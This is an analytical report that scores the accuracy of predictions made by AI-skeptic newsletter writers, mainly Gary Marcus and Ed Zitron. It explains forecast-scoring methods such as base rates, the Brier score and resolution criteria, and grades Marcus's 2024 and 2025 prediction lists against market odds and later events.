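# How well the predictions of skeptical AI newsletters have held up

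## The newsletters, and what it takes to score a forecast

Several widely read newsletters argue that the artificial intelligence (AI) industry oversells its products. Their main target is the large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the basis of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. This report calls the newsletters' writers skeptics because they think current AI is less capable, less reliable or less profitable than its makers and investors say. They have also published forecasts, some in New Year's lists and others in passing remarks that a company would fail or that investment in AI was a bubble, with prices far above what later earnings could justify. By the end of 2025, the deadlines for many of these forecasts had passed.

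### Marcus, Zitron and the rest

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and the founder of a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he traces his doubts about AI to his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, and to weaknesses in factuality, reasoning and compositionality (putting known parts together into new wholes). His newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, was publishing forecasts by Christmas 2022. That year he also argued that "scaling laws", the observed regularities by which bigger models trained on more data get better, would one day stop holding. The newsletter had 50,000 subscribers at the start of 2025, and its front page now lists over 123,000. Marcus thinks weak technology can still do harm, and broadcasters now interview him about safety too. He was the guest in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for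 AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), on the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI.

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm, EZPR, and used to write about video games. He has published the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At* since 2020 and also hosts a podcast, *Better Offline*. Zitron counted just over 49,250 subscribers around the end of 2024, so the two newsletters were then about the same size. By October 2025 he had more than 80,000, according to a *Wired* profile quoted at length in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). His case against AI is mostly about money. According to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, he first made it in March 2024, when he argued that businesses were getting little out of AI and that the companies selling it were betting this would change before their investors' cash ran out. Longreads (2025) pointed out that some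 of his publicity clients work in AI. He told *Wired* that he had not lost any business because of the newsletter.

Less prominent skeptics include Cory Doctorow, Edward Ongweso Jr. and David Karpf. *AI doomerism is misplaced* (Farah, 2026), written for *Salon*, presents Doctorow's argument that AI's dominance is not inevitable. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Riley, 2024) presents Ongweso and Karpf as critics of a hostile account of the skeptics by the technology journalist Casey Newton.

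The record of these writers matters because other people rely on them. *Slate* and the public radio station WNYC went to Zitron to explain the bursting of the AI bubble. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, called his pieces on AI finance "must-reads, even for his critics" when it introduced a podcast episode with him, *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025). In his 2026 review of Zitron's forecasts, *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the software engineer Dan Luu observes that people who cite Zitron usually point to "this guy who looked at the numbers" rather than to a particular argument, and treat their own claim as backed by the numbers.

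Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* also introduces Marcus as "highly respected". The broadcaster Andrew Keen went further, calling his warnings "eerily accurate" and saying 2025 could pass for a year that Marcus had scripted. Luu's view of Zitron was roughly the opposite. General impressions like these are hard to dispute or check, and memory makes them less reliable. Heer (2026), in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, complains of a "vast difference" between what Zitron writes and what people remember of it. The only way to avoid these problems is to check each forecast in its original words.

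### Forecasts and other claims

A typical newsletter post mixes forecasts with several other kinds of statement, and a fair score has to leave the others out.

"Language models hallucinate", meaning that they present false statements as fact, is a description. Anyone could check it on the day of writing, and getting it right shows a grasp of the present. It is no evidence of foresight. Opinions are different again, since no event can prove them wrong. On 9 September 2026 Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, wrote that "the time for a public boycott has come". A reader can agree or disagree, and waiting will not settle it. The very next day he published a real forecast, in the title of Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. It has an event and a date. (It is also an unusually safe thing to publish, since nobody would be around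 to mark it wrong.)

Claims about the past cause the most confusion, because they sound like part of the same argument as the predictions. In December 2024 Zitron wrote that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Luu quotes both and, rightly, scores neither as a prediction. The 2024 claim was wrong when Zitron made it. Earlier that year OpenAI had released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An error like that is evidence of how well Zitron reports on the industry, and counting it as a failed forecast would make his predictions look less accurate than they were.

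Adding "will continue to" to a description turns it into a forecast, at least grammatically. Marcus did this several times in his list for 2025, for instance when he wrote that hallucinations "will continue to haunt generative AI". That prediction has a date, so it should be scored. But most of its content was already true when he wrote it, and a count of correct predictions that ignores this will overstate his skill as a forecaster.

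### Four questions for the scorer

Scoring a forecast means finding out what the forecaster said and when, what would make the forecast true, what happened, and how likely that outcome looked at the time. These can be hard to establish. For example, Marcus recalls predicting in November 2022 that LLMs "would not immediately markedly improve" voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa.

That wording dates from the start of 2025, when Marcus summarized something he had written more than two years earlier. Summaries written after the event tend to drift toward what happened, even when the writer is honest. A scorer should use the wording and date of the original post, if it survives.

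The two adverbs, "immediately" and "markedly", are also vague. The forecast lacks resolution criteria, the written rule that fixes what would make it true or false, and by when. One possible rule is that the Alexa forecast is true if, by 31 December 2023, Amazon had not released to the general public a version of Alexa that runs on an LLM. Somebody else might allow only six months, or want a survey of users. Several rules would be reasonable, but the scorer has to choose one before looking at the outcome, to avoid picking whichever reading gives the answer they wanted. That is no longer possible with old forecasts, because the outcomes are already known. The best substitute is to ask how an ordinary reader would have understood the words when they appeared, and to admit it when two fair readings lead to different verdicts.

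Forecasters can spare others this work by making specific predictions. In another item on his 2025 list, Marcus predicted that no single AI system would solve more than four of a published set of tasks by the end of the year. The tasks came from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Because the prediction includes a number, a date and a public list, people can disagree only about what "solve" means.

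Marcus reports that his forecast about Alexa held throughout 2024. Forecasters are poor judges of their own work, so evidence of the outcome should come from another source whenever possible. Amazon's release history supports his report. The company began rolling out Alexa+, its LLM-based version, in 2025, so the forecast is true under the rule above.

How much credit he deserves for it depends on the base rate, which is how often forecasts of a given kind come true. Suppose that 95 of every 100 large companies survive any given year. A forecaster who predicts that one of them will still exist a year from now has told the reader almost nothing, because that forecast has a 95% chance of being right before we know anything else about the company. A forecast that the company will be gone has only a 5% chance, so a writer who gets several of those right knows something or has been very lucky.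 I think the Alexa forecast was on the easy side, if only because large companies rarely rebuild a mass-market product within months of a new technique appearing.

Many of the skeptics' predictions are status quo forecasts, which hold that something will stay as it is. For example, Marcus predicted that copyright lawsuits over generative AI would continue through 2025. Lawsuits of that size usually run for years, so the prediction was close to certain from the start. Status quo forecasts usually come true, so a writer who makes enough of them can get a high percentage right while taking little risk.

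Some forecasts of no change can still be informative. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who then ran the AI company xAI, guessed that AI smarter than any single human would arrive around the end of 2025. Marcus replied that 2025 would not bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Marcus was predicting no change, but a prominent person in the industry had publicly disagreed. It therefore helps to know whether informed people disputed each forecast when it was made, because a correct forecast that nobody disputed deserves little credit.

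### The Brier score

When forecasters give probabilities, there is a standard way to combine accuracy and confidence in one number. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, they score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it does not happen, they score (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which is 81 times as high. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

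If a forecaster makes ten forecasts at 90% and nine come true, the average score is 0.09, which is good. If only five come true, the average is 0.41, and saying 50% every time would have scored better. Squaring the gap also means that forecasters can't expect to gain by overstating their confidence. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 by saying 90%.

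Forecasters can improve their Brier score by adding easy predictions, which matters a good deal for newsletters. One false forecast at 90% scores 0.81. Adding 99 correct forecasts of near-certainties at 99.9% each lowers the average to about 0.008, which looks superb. Luu points out that enough predictions that could hardly fail would outweigh any number of bad misses, but would give no reason to trust the forecaster on anything difficult. Brier scores are therefore most useful for comparing people who answered the same questions.

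A more basic obstacle is that the skeptics rarely give probabilities. Marcus sorted his 2025 list into high, medium and low confidence. If "high" means 80%, the penalty for a miss is 0.64; if it means 99%, the penalty is 0.98. The scorer would have to choose the probability, and that choice would decide the result. Zitron mostly conveys confidence through rhetoric, which is even harder to convert into a probability.

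### Verdicts and the cut-off date

For these reasons the main scale is in words. Each forecast gets one of four verdicts, along with a note on whether informed people disputed it at the time:

- True: events matched the forecast on the most natural reading of its words.
- Partly true: one part held and another failed, or two fair readings give different answers.
- False: events went against the forecast on any fair reading.
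- Cannot be scored: nothing that happened by the cut-off could have settled it, usually because it had no date or because its key term had no agreed meaning.

The cut-off is 31 December 2025. A forecast with a later deadline cannot be scored at that point, however likely or unlikely it looked. For example, when asked when the AI bubble would pop, Zitron answered "No later than Q2 2026".

Forecasts need a fixed date for scoring, because otherwise either side could wait for a week when the news supported it. On 5 November 2026 Marcus told readers of *Marcus on AI* that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped", and he offered five new predictions the day after a market drop of $2.5 trillion. Neither a fall in share prices in late 2026 nor a better model released that year can change whether a forecast about 2025 was correct. Evidence from 2026 still matters, and this report gives it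 separately from the verdict where it affects the overall assessment.

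## Making a vague forecast scorable: Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

On 10 March 2024 Marcus tweeted seven predictions, in under fifty words, about where AI would stand at the end of that year. When he reviewed them at the turn of the year, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released. He has also scored himself seven out of seven. In 2025 he asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, for a critique, and Habryka gave him 3.25 out of seven.

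The table shows Habryka's marks, each between 0 and 1, next to a verdict on the four-level scale. A moat is an advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers or profits.

| Prediction for the end of 2024 | Habryka's mark | Verdict | Did informed people dispute it when he made it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 GPT-4-level models | 0.35 | False | Yes, in both directions |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Partly true | Yes |
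| Price wars | 1 | True | Little |
| Very little moat for anyone | 0.8 | Partly true | Yes |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | True | Little |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Cannot be scored | Yes |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Partly true | Little |

### The inversion test

Habryka wrote the opposite of each prediction and asked which of the two looked more correct in hindsight. The opposite of "7 to 10 GPT-4-level models", for instance, is "fewer than 7 or more than 10". By the end of the year, a scorer who looks only for evidence supporting a vague prediction will usually find some. Writing down the opposite makes the contrary evidence harder to ignore.

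But the opposite of a vague phrase is also vague, and the scorer chooses its wording. Habryka's opposite of "very little moat" was a leading company that hardly had to worry about competition. A company could have a decent moat without being that secure, so this wording favored Marcus. For "modest" adoption, Habryka's opposite was that companies would either barely use AI or adopt it about as fast as any technology in American history. Ordinary brisk growth fits neither description. Habryka thought adoption had been so fast that this gap didn't matter, and he gave Marcus no credit.

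Marcus called the critique uncharitable and "redolent of motivated reasoning". He conceded that 7 to 10 had been an underestimate, but said that only about two such models existed when he wrote, and that his number had surprised people. The zero for "no massive advance" annoyed him most, because he had explicitly named GPT-5 as the yardstick when "practically everybody" thought it was imminent, and no GPT-5 had appeared. On adoption, he replied that running a pilot does not count as adopting the technology. On profits, he accused Habryka of inventing a definition.

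One other person in the discussion sided with Marcus on nearly everything and remembered 2024 as a year of growing doubt about LLMs. Another rejected most of Marcus's complaints but agreed with him about profits. Habryka allowed that one could argue 4 of the 7 predictions were correct, but thought 5 would be a serious stretch.

The two totals are 3.75 points apart. Accepting Marcus's side on the massive advance, adoption and profits would close 2.9 of those points, so most of the gap comes from disagreement over what a few words meant. Similar totals can also hide disagreement. Around the end of 2024 lhl, a user of the social network Nostr, marked the first four items right, wrong, half right and half right, for a total of 2 out of 4. Habryka's marks for the same items add up to 2.15, but the two scorers gave the same mark on only one of them.

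### How many models?

A "GPT-4-level" model could mean one trained with as much computing power as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, or one that performs as well. Habryka counted by computing power, relying on Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Epoch reviewed the releases of developers with enough hardware, then searched benchmark results for other models that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model known to exceed that threshold. Habryka counted at least 20 such models for 2024, from more than ten companies.

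In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) counted 70 models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The models came from 18 organizations.

Marcus may have meant companies when he wrote "models", since he used the same range for the number of ways profits would split. A proper version of that reading would be:

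> On 31 December 2024, at least 7 and at most 10 organizations will have a model that ranks above the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena.

The count is 18, so the prediction is false. It is also false if we count models or training runs. The best case for Marcus comes from lhl, who marked the prediction right and named nine developers besides OpenAI with a GPT-4-class model, but lhl was giving examples rather than a full count.

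The item shouldn't count as partly true just because there were more than seven models. One end of a missed range always holds, so every missed range would then be partly true. "At least 7" would have been true, but it is less clear how much credit it would have deserved. Marcus remembers people finding his number high, while one of Habryka's commenters said that people who followed chip production had expected dozens of such models since mid-2023.

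More precise predictions would not have been much longer. *Grading my 2024 AI predictions* looks back at its author's January 2024 predictions that a music-generating app would reach a million users by July and that someone would release an open-source GPT-4-level model. The author could mark both correct without having to argue about what they meant.

### Was there a massive advance?

Marcus's wording joined a claim about GPT-5 with a broader claim of "no massive advance", and the two need to be scored separately. OpenAI released nothing called GPT-5 in 2024, but it released o1, first as a preview in September, and announced o3 on 20 December. Whether the broader claim was right depends mainly on those two models.

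Habryka considered reasoning models the biggest advance since roughly the transformer, the 2017 design on which today's LLMs are built. Willison explained that developers had until then improved models mostly by using more computing power in training, whereas a reasoning model could also solve harder problems by using more on each answer. In lhl's figures, the small version of o1 solved 67.2% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, against 32.5% for a 2023 version of GPT-4. Willison (2025), reviewing the following year in *2025*, called reasoning a signature feature of models from nearly every major AI lab.

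The opposing case is also reasonable. One commenter argued that a better base model improves everything people build on it, whereas reasoning models still failed in much the same ways as older ones. The public could not use o3 in 2024, and its most impressive result probably took more than $1 million of computing. OpenAI eventually released a different model from the one it had announced, so the December results are a poor guide to what anyone could have used.

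Marcus was closer to right about model size. In March 2024, most people expected GPT-5 to be a much bigger GPT-4. By that autumn, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts, AI companies were reportedly getting too little from ever-larger training runs. OpenAI released a bigger model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing.

At the start of 2025 Marcus explained that by a "GPT-5 level" model he meant a huge leap "across the board", and suggested that models like o1 were only incrementally better than GPT-4 outside certain kinds of task. He has a good case under that definition, but he published it after o1 came out, and his tweet had ruled out any massive advance. The prediction is partly true, because GPT-5 did not come out in 2024 but o1 was a massive advance in the ordinary sense of the words.

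Prediction markets had to deal with the same ambiguity in advance, because people had money at stake. Their users trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Kalshi would accept only a model named GPT-5. Its rule, quoted in Manifold's *Is there a Kalshi/Polymarket arbitrage regarding the GPT-5 release?*, expressly excluded any "spiritual successor" to GPT-4. Polymarket would also accept a model with another name if people recognized it as a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In the last trades listed by Struct, a site that tracks such markets, a "no" share on Polymarket's question cost 99.9 cents on the dollar. Bettors there evidently did not think o1 qualified, which is a point in Marcus's favor.

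The cleanest repair is to split the item in two:

> OpenAI will not make a model named GPT-5 available to the general public by 31 December 2024.

> On a test chosen in advance, no model released to the public by that date will beat GPT-4 by more than GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5.

The forecast about the name came true, but it depended on OpenAI's branding. If the company had called o1 "GPT-5", the forecast would have failed without any change in the technology. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5 would be a system combining much of the company's technology, including o3 (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

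The forecast about size can be tested on Aider, a programming leaderboard. lhl reports scores of 57.9% for GPT-3.5, 66.2% for the original GPT-4 and 84.2% for the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4 gained 8.3 points over GPT-3.5, and the 2024 gain over GPT-4 was 18 points, so the forecast is false on this test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not a reasoning model, so the forecast fails here even without o1. One programming test is weak evidence about AI in general, and a fair rule would have used several tests in different fields, chosen before the year began.

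A commenter on Habryka's critique suggested a narrower version of the prediction, which ruled out only a leap from scaling up training as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The commenter thought this version would have been clearly correct, but that few people they knew would have disagreed with it. Narrowing a forecast can make it more accurate but also easier to get right, in which case the forecaster deserves less credit.

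### Adoption and profits

"Modest lasting corporate adoption" is harder to make scorable. It could mean that adoption would be modest and would last, or that only a modest amount of it would last. Either way, nobody could tell on 31 December 2024 whether a system a company had installed that autumn would still be running years later.

Habryka justified a zero by saying that every company seemed to be trying to put AI into its products. Marcus is right that trying is different from adopting, and several commenters agreed. But there was some evidence of real use. In a survey by the consultancy Bain, the average number of AI uses in production doubled between October 2023 and December 2024. A Census Bureau survey showed business use growing about 78% a year.

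Even with these figures, the prediction cannot be scored, because they give the growth rate and not the share itself. At 78% a year, a share of 5% becomes 9% and a share of 40% becomes 71%, and many people would call only the 9% modest. Marcus gave no threshold. To be scorable, the prediction needed to name a survey and a percentage, and any percentage chosen now would decide the verdict.

The disagreement about profits is over whether to count Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. Habryka counted it, and noted that it was earning more than OpenAI and Anthropic together cost to run. Marcus excluded hardware companies when he scored himself. The tweet did not mention that exclusion, but it is the natural reading, since a list about models, price wars and moats is about the companies that sell models. Marcus seems to have noticed the omission, because he wrote an exception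 for chipmakers into his next list of predictions.

Even leaving Nvidia out, the prediction is only partly true. Marcus was right that nobody would make a fortune selling models in 2024, but wrong to expect modest profits split seven to ten ways, since he reported that most of the companies involved had lost money. Few people would have disputed the correct part, because investors in these companies were betting on later years. OpenAI did not expect a profit before 2029.

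The remaining predictions caused less argument. Both men agreed that hallucinations still had no robust solution, but Marcus had only predicted that the status quo would continue. Prices fell steeply, as he predicted, but he was extending a visible trend, since OpenAI had already made its newer GPT-4 Turbo two-thirds cheaper than GPT-4 by December 2023. His claim about moats was partly true, because rivals caught up with OpenAI's technology, though the leading companies mostly kept their places. Investors seem to have disagreed with that claim, since they valued OpenAI at over $150 billion later in 2024.

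### The odds on GPT-5

Marcus's best argument is that he deserved credit for a forecast most people would have bet against. The record largely supports him on what other people expected. In January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 appearing before 2025 at 76%, and the typical forecast on another site was for September 2024. Expectations were still high eleven days after his tweet, when CGTN's *OpenAI reportedly to launch 'materially better' GPT-5 in mid-2024* (2024) relayed a report that the company was on track for a summer launch.

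Suppose someone had given a 90% chance that GPT-5 would not come out in 2024. That is a 10% chance of release, and since it did not come out, the Brier score is (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01. The market put the chance of release at 76%, so its score is (0.76 − 0)² = 0.58, which is bad for a crowd. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024), published the day after Marcus's tweet, describes a study in which human forecasters as a group averaged 0.19 over 31 questions.

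A single question is weak evidence of skill. Events that a well-calibrated market gives a 76% chance fail to happen about one time in four. The market's estimate is also from January, while Marcus wrote in March, with two more months of news. Timing makes a large difference. Later in 2024, Manifold's *OpenAI* page put the chance of a release before 2025 at 4%. The market's Brier score would then have been 0.002, and anyone forecasting "no" was agreeing with it.

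The lengthening gaps between earlier GPT releases were also a reason to doubt the market. OpenAI took about 8 months to get from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 15 to get to GPT-3, and 34 to get to GPT-4. If the next step had taken as long as the last one, GPT-5 would have arrived at the end of 2025. It became available on 7 August 2025, according to the Metaculus forecasting question *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024). Marcus was right not to share the bettors' expectation that OpenAI would break its pattern of lengthening gaps.

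But Marcus forecast no GPT-5 "or disappointing GPT-5", so he would also be right if GPT-5 came out and disappointed. If bettors had thought a released GPT-5 was as likely to disappoint as not, the chance of his being wrong would have been half of the 76% chance of a release, or 38%, leaving a 62% chance that he was right.

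## Scoring an annual list: Marcus's 25 predictions for 2025

Marcus's list for 2025 is easier to score than his 2024 tweet, because he wrote whole sentences and indicated how sure he was. He made 17 of the 25 predictions with high confidence, 6 with medium and 2 with low. In December 2025 Marcus reported that 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions had proved correct. He didn't say which one failed or give a score for the other eight.

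His count is about right. On the four-level scale, 15 of the 17 high-confidence predictions are true and two are partly true. Only one of the eight less confident predictions is clearly true. But in nearly all the high-confidence predictions, Marcus expected things to stay as they were, so the predictions people doubted at the time deserve the closest look.

### AGI, the Brundage tasks and agents

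Musk was not the only person who expected AGI by the end of 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor checked a dozen forecasts about the year, including one from the programmer Victor Taelin, who was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have an algorithm as good as he was at proving theorems with a computer. Taylor marked Taelin's forecast false and Musk's "mostly false", since AI's abilities are so uneven that the comparison is hard to make.

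Hobbyist forecasters agreed with Marcus. In April 2025, Manifold's market *Will we get AGI before 2026?* put the chance at 5%. Metaculus's question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* drew 107 forecasters and resolved No. Marcus contradicted a famous executive but agreed with the betting odds, so he deserves only modest credit.

The most precise item on the list came from the bet with Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage agreed on odds of 10 to 1 and took their criteria from two of Marcus's earlier essays. The tasks include reading a novel and answering questions about it reliably, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a symbolic form that a computer can verify. The bet runs to the end of 2027, and in January 2025 the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.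 His forecast for 2025 alone was probably safer, since developers had two fewer years. Taylor judged that forecast correct, reasoning that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not any four of the tasks.

Marcus also predicted that people would endlessly hype AI agents, which would remain "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, for instance by operating a web browser. Many informed people expected more. The investment firm Radical Ventures (2025) predicted that web agents would go mainstream that year and become the next major consumer application. In December it judged this prediction wrong, despite the heavily publicized launch of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator. One enthusiast whom Taylor quotes thought that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after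 six more months of improvement.

Some evidence points the other way. The newsletter Why Try AI (2025) predicted that an agent would reliably automate at least three common, well-defined business workflows by the end of the year, and its writer scored this as an easy win. The articles behind that score describe agents as reliable for repetitive administrative work but inconsistent with customers. That also fits Marcus's forecast, because he made an exception for narrow uses. The exception is generous, since almost any task that an agent does well can be described as narrow after the fact. Programming is the hardest case for his forecast, because many programmers were using agents by late 2025 and software is not a narrow field, though programmers still had to check the results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September,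 which Taylor marked false.

The agents prediction is therefore true for 2025, but it would have been much riskier a year later. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits predictions made in mid-January 2026 about the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time. By early March, those predictions already seemed clearly too conservative.

### Jobs, radiologists and driverless cars

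Marcus predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and probably less than 5%. In the United States, 10% would have been about 17 million people. One reader commented that even 5 to 10 percent would be massive for a single year, and another asked whether 0% would count as a success, which it would. On Metaculus, the median answer of 15 forecasters to *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* was 9.75% for 2030, so Marcus's ceiling for 2025 was about the level they expected five years later.

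Exact figures would be hard to get. Another reader pointed out that companies have reasons to blame AI for layoffs, and had seen an unsourced claim that 13% of workers lost their jobs to AI in 2024. But the prediction's threshold, a tenth of all workers, was high enough that these problems hardly matter. An expert panel that Taylor cites estimated that people used AI in about 2% of work hours. Economists had found some decline in hiring of young people in the most exposed occupations, which is serious for those affected, but they are far fewer than a tenth of all workers.

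The radiology item was a reply to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that universities should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them in five years. Semafor's *How AI is changing radiology* (May 2025) reported that the number of American radiologists had instead risen and that the field had become more efficient. Fortune (2026) later reported that average pay rose 9% to $571,000 in 2025, and that there were 7,469 job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that people who predicted the end of radiology confused reading scans with the whole job. Marcus was right that AI would replace few radiologists, if any, but the forecast he was disputing had already failed by 2021, when Hinton's five years ended.

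Marcus predicted that fully driverless cars would run in only "a modest number of cities", mainly in the West and mostly in good weather, and that human drivers would remain a large part of the economy. By late 2025 Waymo, the American market leader, was running driverless taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Chinese companies were doing the same in about as many cities, including Wuhan, Beijing and Shenzhen. The prediction is partly true, because the number of cities was modest but they were not mainly in the West.

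"Modest" would also have allowed for a lot of growth. Manifold's *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi*, a question about the start of 2025, counted only cities of more than 300,000 people where anyone could book a car with no backup driver. Traders at one point put the chance at 73%. The world has over a thousand cities of that size, so Marcus could have called service in even fifty of them modest. On this subject he cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel on 1 January 2018 and has promised to review them every year until 2050. In his eighth review, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall, although readers had often thought them too pessimistic.

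### Profits, customers and o3

Profits from AI models were "modest or nonexistent" in 2025, as Marcus predicted. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* sets out the industry's usual explanation, that each model earns enough to cover its own development, but the company loses money because it spends more than the surplus on the next one. Marcus's prediction was true whether or not that explanation is right, so it doesn't show whether the business is sound.

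Revenue was much harder to predict. In March 2025, the median forecast from the nine forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) was $17.5 billion in combined annualized revenue at the end of the year. OpenAI alone ended the year above $20 billion. A skeptic who forecast weak revenue would have taken a real risk and been wrong. Marcus made a prediction only about profits, which few people expected.

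He gave medium confidence to the forecast that companies would keep experimenting but that their adoption of "production-grade systems scaled out in the real-world" would be tentative. This has the same defect as his 2024 prediction of "modest" adoption. The growth in revenue shows that customers were paying for a great deal of AI, while the articles cited by Why Try AI suggest that they trusted agents mainly with routine office work. Someone could describe that as tentative, and someone else could describe it as the fastest spread of any business software. A scorable version would have been something like this:

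> In a named survey of large companies, fewer than 25% will report that they have deployed an AI system across the whole company by 31 December 2025.

Marcus's prediction about o3 is hard to score, but it was partly true. He predicted that few companies and even fewer consumers would use o3 widely, because they would doubt that it was robust enough to justify its price. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, cut its price to developers by 80% in June, and replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August. That month Altman wrote that before GPT-5, only 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users had used a reasoning model on a given day. So Marcus was right about consumers, but his explanation was poor, because free users mostly had no access to o3 and Plus subscribers paid nothing extra for it.

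### The cyberattack

Marcus had low confidence in the most dramatic item on the list. He wrote, "We may well see a large-scale cyberattack", with generative AI as an important cause. Metaculus's question on whether such an attack would happen (2025) had a forecast of 19%, based on only three people's predictions.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to spy on about thirty organizations, and had broken into a few of them. AI carried out 80% to 90% of the work, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki. AI's causal role is therefore clear if we accept Anthropic's account of its own product. Whether the attack was "large-scale" depends on how we measure scale. A Wall Street Journal opinion piece published ten days later called it that in its title, *The First Large-Scale Cyberattack by AI* (2025).

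Forecasters had already used a stricter test. Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, a question about the period before 2025, required a death, at least $10 million in damage, or an attack that stopped a hospital, government facility or sizable company from performing its basic functions. It resolved as No. The attack Anthropic disclosed doesn't clearly meet that standard, because the intruders were stealing information rather than shutting anything down. The month after the disclosure, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a question on whether a state's AI-enabled attack would seriously disrupt critical infrastructure by July 2026, so its forecasters evidently thought that kind of damage had not yet happened.

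The cyberattack prediction is partly true. Marcus deserves more credit for it than for most of the true predictions, because he was forecasting a change, and the few people who estimated its probability thought it unlikely.

### All 25 verdicts

Several of the remaining predictions are easy to score. Lawyers were still fighting over copyright on 26 December, when Bloomberg Government published *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025). In September, a judge had given preliminary approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors. Valuations, which Marcus thought might start to fall, were still climbing fast in December, according to Fortune's *The AI boom is driving valuations sky high almost overnight* (2025).

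The regulation item contained two forecasts. Marcus was right that American consumers would get very little protection from generative AI, and in December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Marcus's forecast that much of the world would "increasingly look to Europe for guidance" held up less well, as the European Commission proposed delaying parts of its own AI law in November.

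In the last high-confidence item, Marcus stood by three predictions he had made an hour before OpenAI announced o3. According to a reader's paraphrase in the comments, he predicted that o3 would amaze people at first and work best in domains like math problems. Both happened, and the verdict below is based on that paraphrase.

| Confidence | Prediction for 2025 | Outcome by 31 December 2025 | Verdict | Disputed beforehand? |
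|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No AGI | No major lab claimed to have it; Metaculus resolved its question as No | True | Yes |
| High | No system solves more than 4 Marcus-Brundage tasks | Perhaps one task, in Taylor's year-end review | True | Yes |
| High | Modest or no profits from models | Developers were still spending more than they earned | True | Little |
| High | Little US regulation; the world looks to Europe | Trump's December order opposed state rules, but Europe moved to delay its own | Partly true | Little |
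| High | AI safety institutes lack legal power | The UK and US renamed their institutes in February and June, but neither gained the power to stop a model | True | No |
| High | AI stays unreliable | Why Try AI's year-end review noted inconsistency with customers | True | No |
| High | Hallucinations continue | GPT-5, released in August, still hallucinated | True | No |
| High | Reasoning errors continue | Best score on a hard expert exam was 37.2%, in Taylor's year-end review | True | No |
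| High | Agents hyped but unreliable outside narrow uses | Radical Ventures conceded in December that web agents had not gone mainstream | True | Yes |
| High | Humanoid robots hyped, but none close to Rosie, the cartoon robot maid | Reviewers panned an early home robot, as Marcus noted in December | True | Little |
| High | OpenAI previews products long before release | In July it announced a math-olympiad model that was many months from release | True | No |
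| High | Few if any radiologists replaced | Semafor reported in May that their number had grown | True | Little |
| High | Driverless cars in a modest number of cities, mainly Western | About as many Chinese as American cities by late 2025 | Partly true | Little |
| High | Copyright lawsuits continue | Bloomberg Government listed pending cases on 26 December | True | No |
| High | Power use rises; few companies are open about theirs | Data centers used more power, and most developers published little about their own use | True | No |
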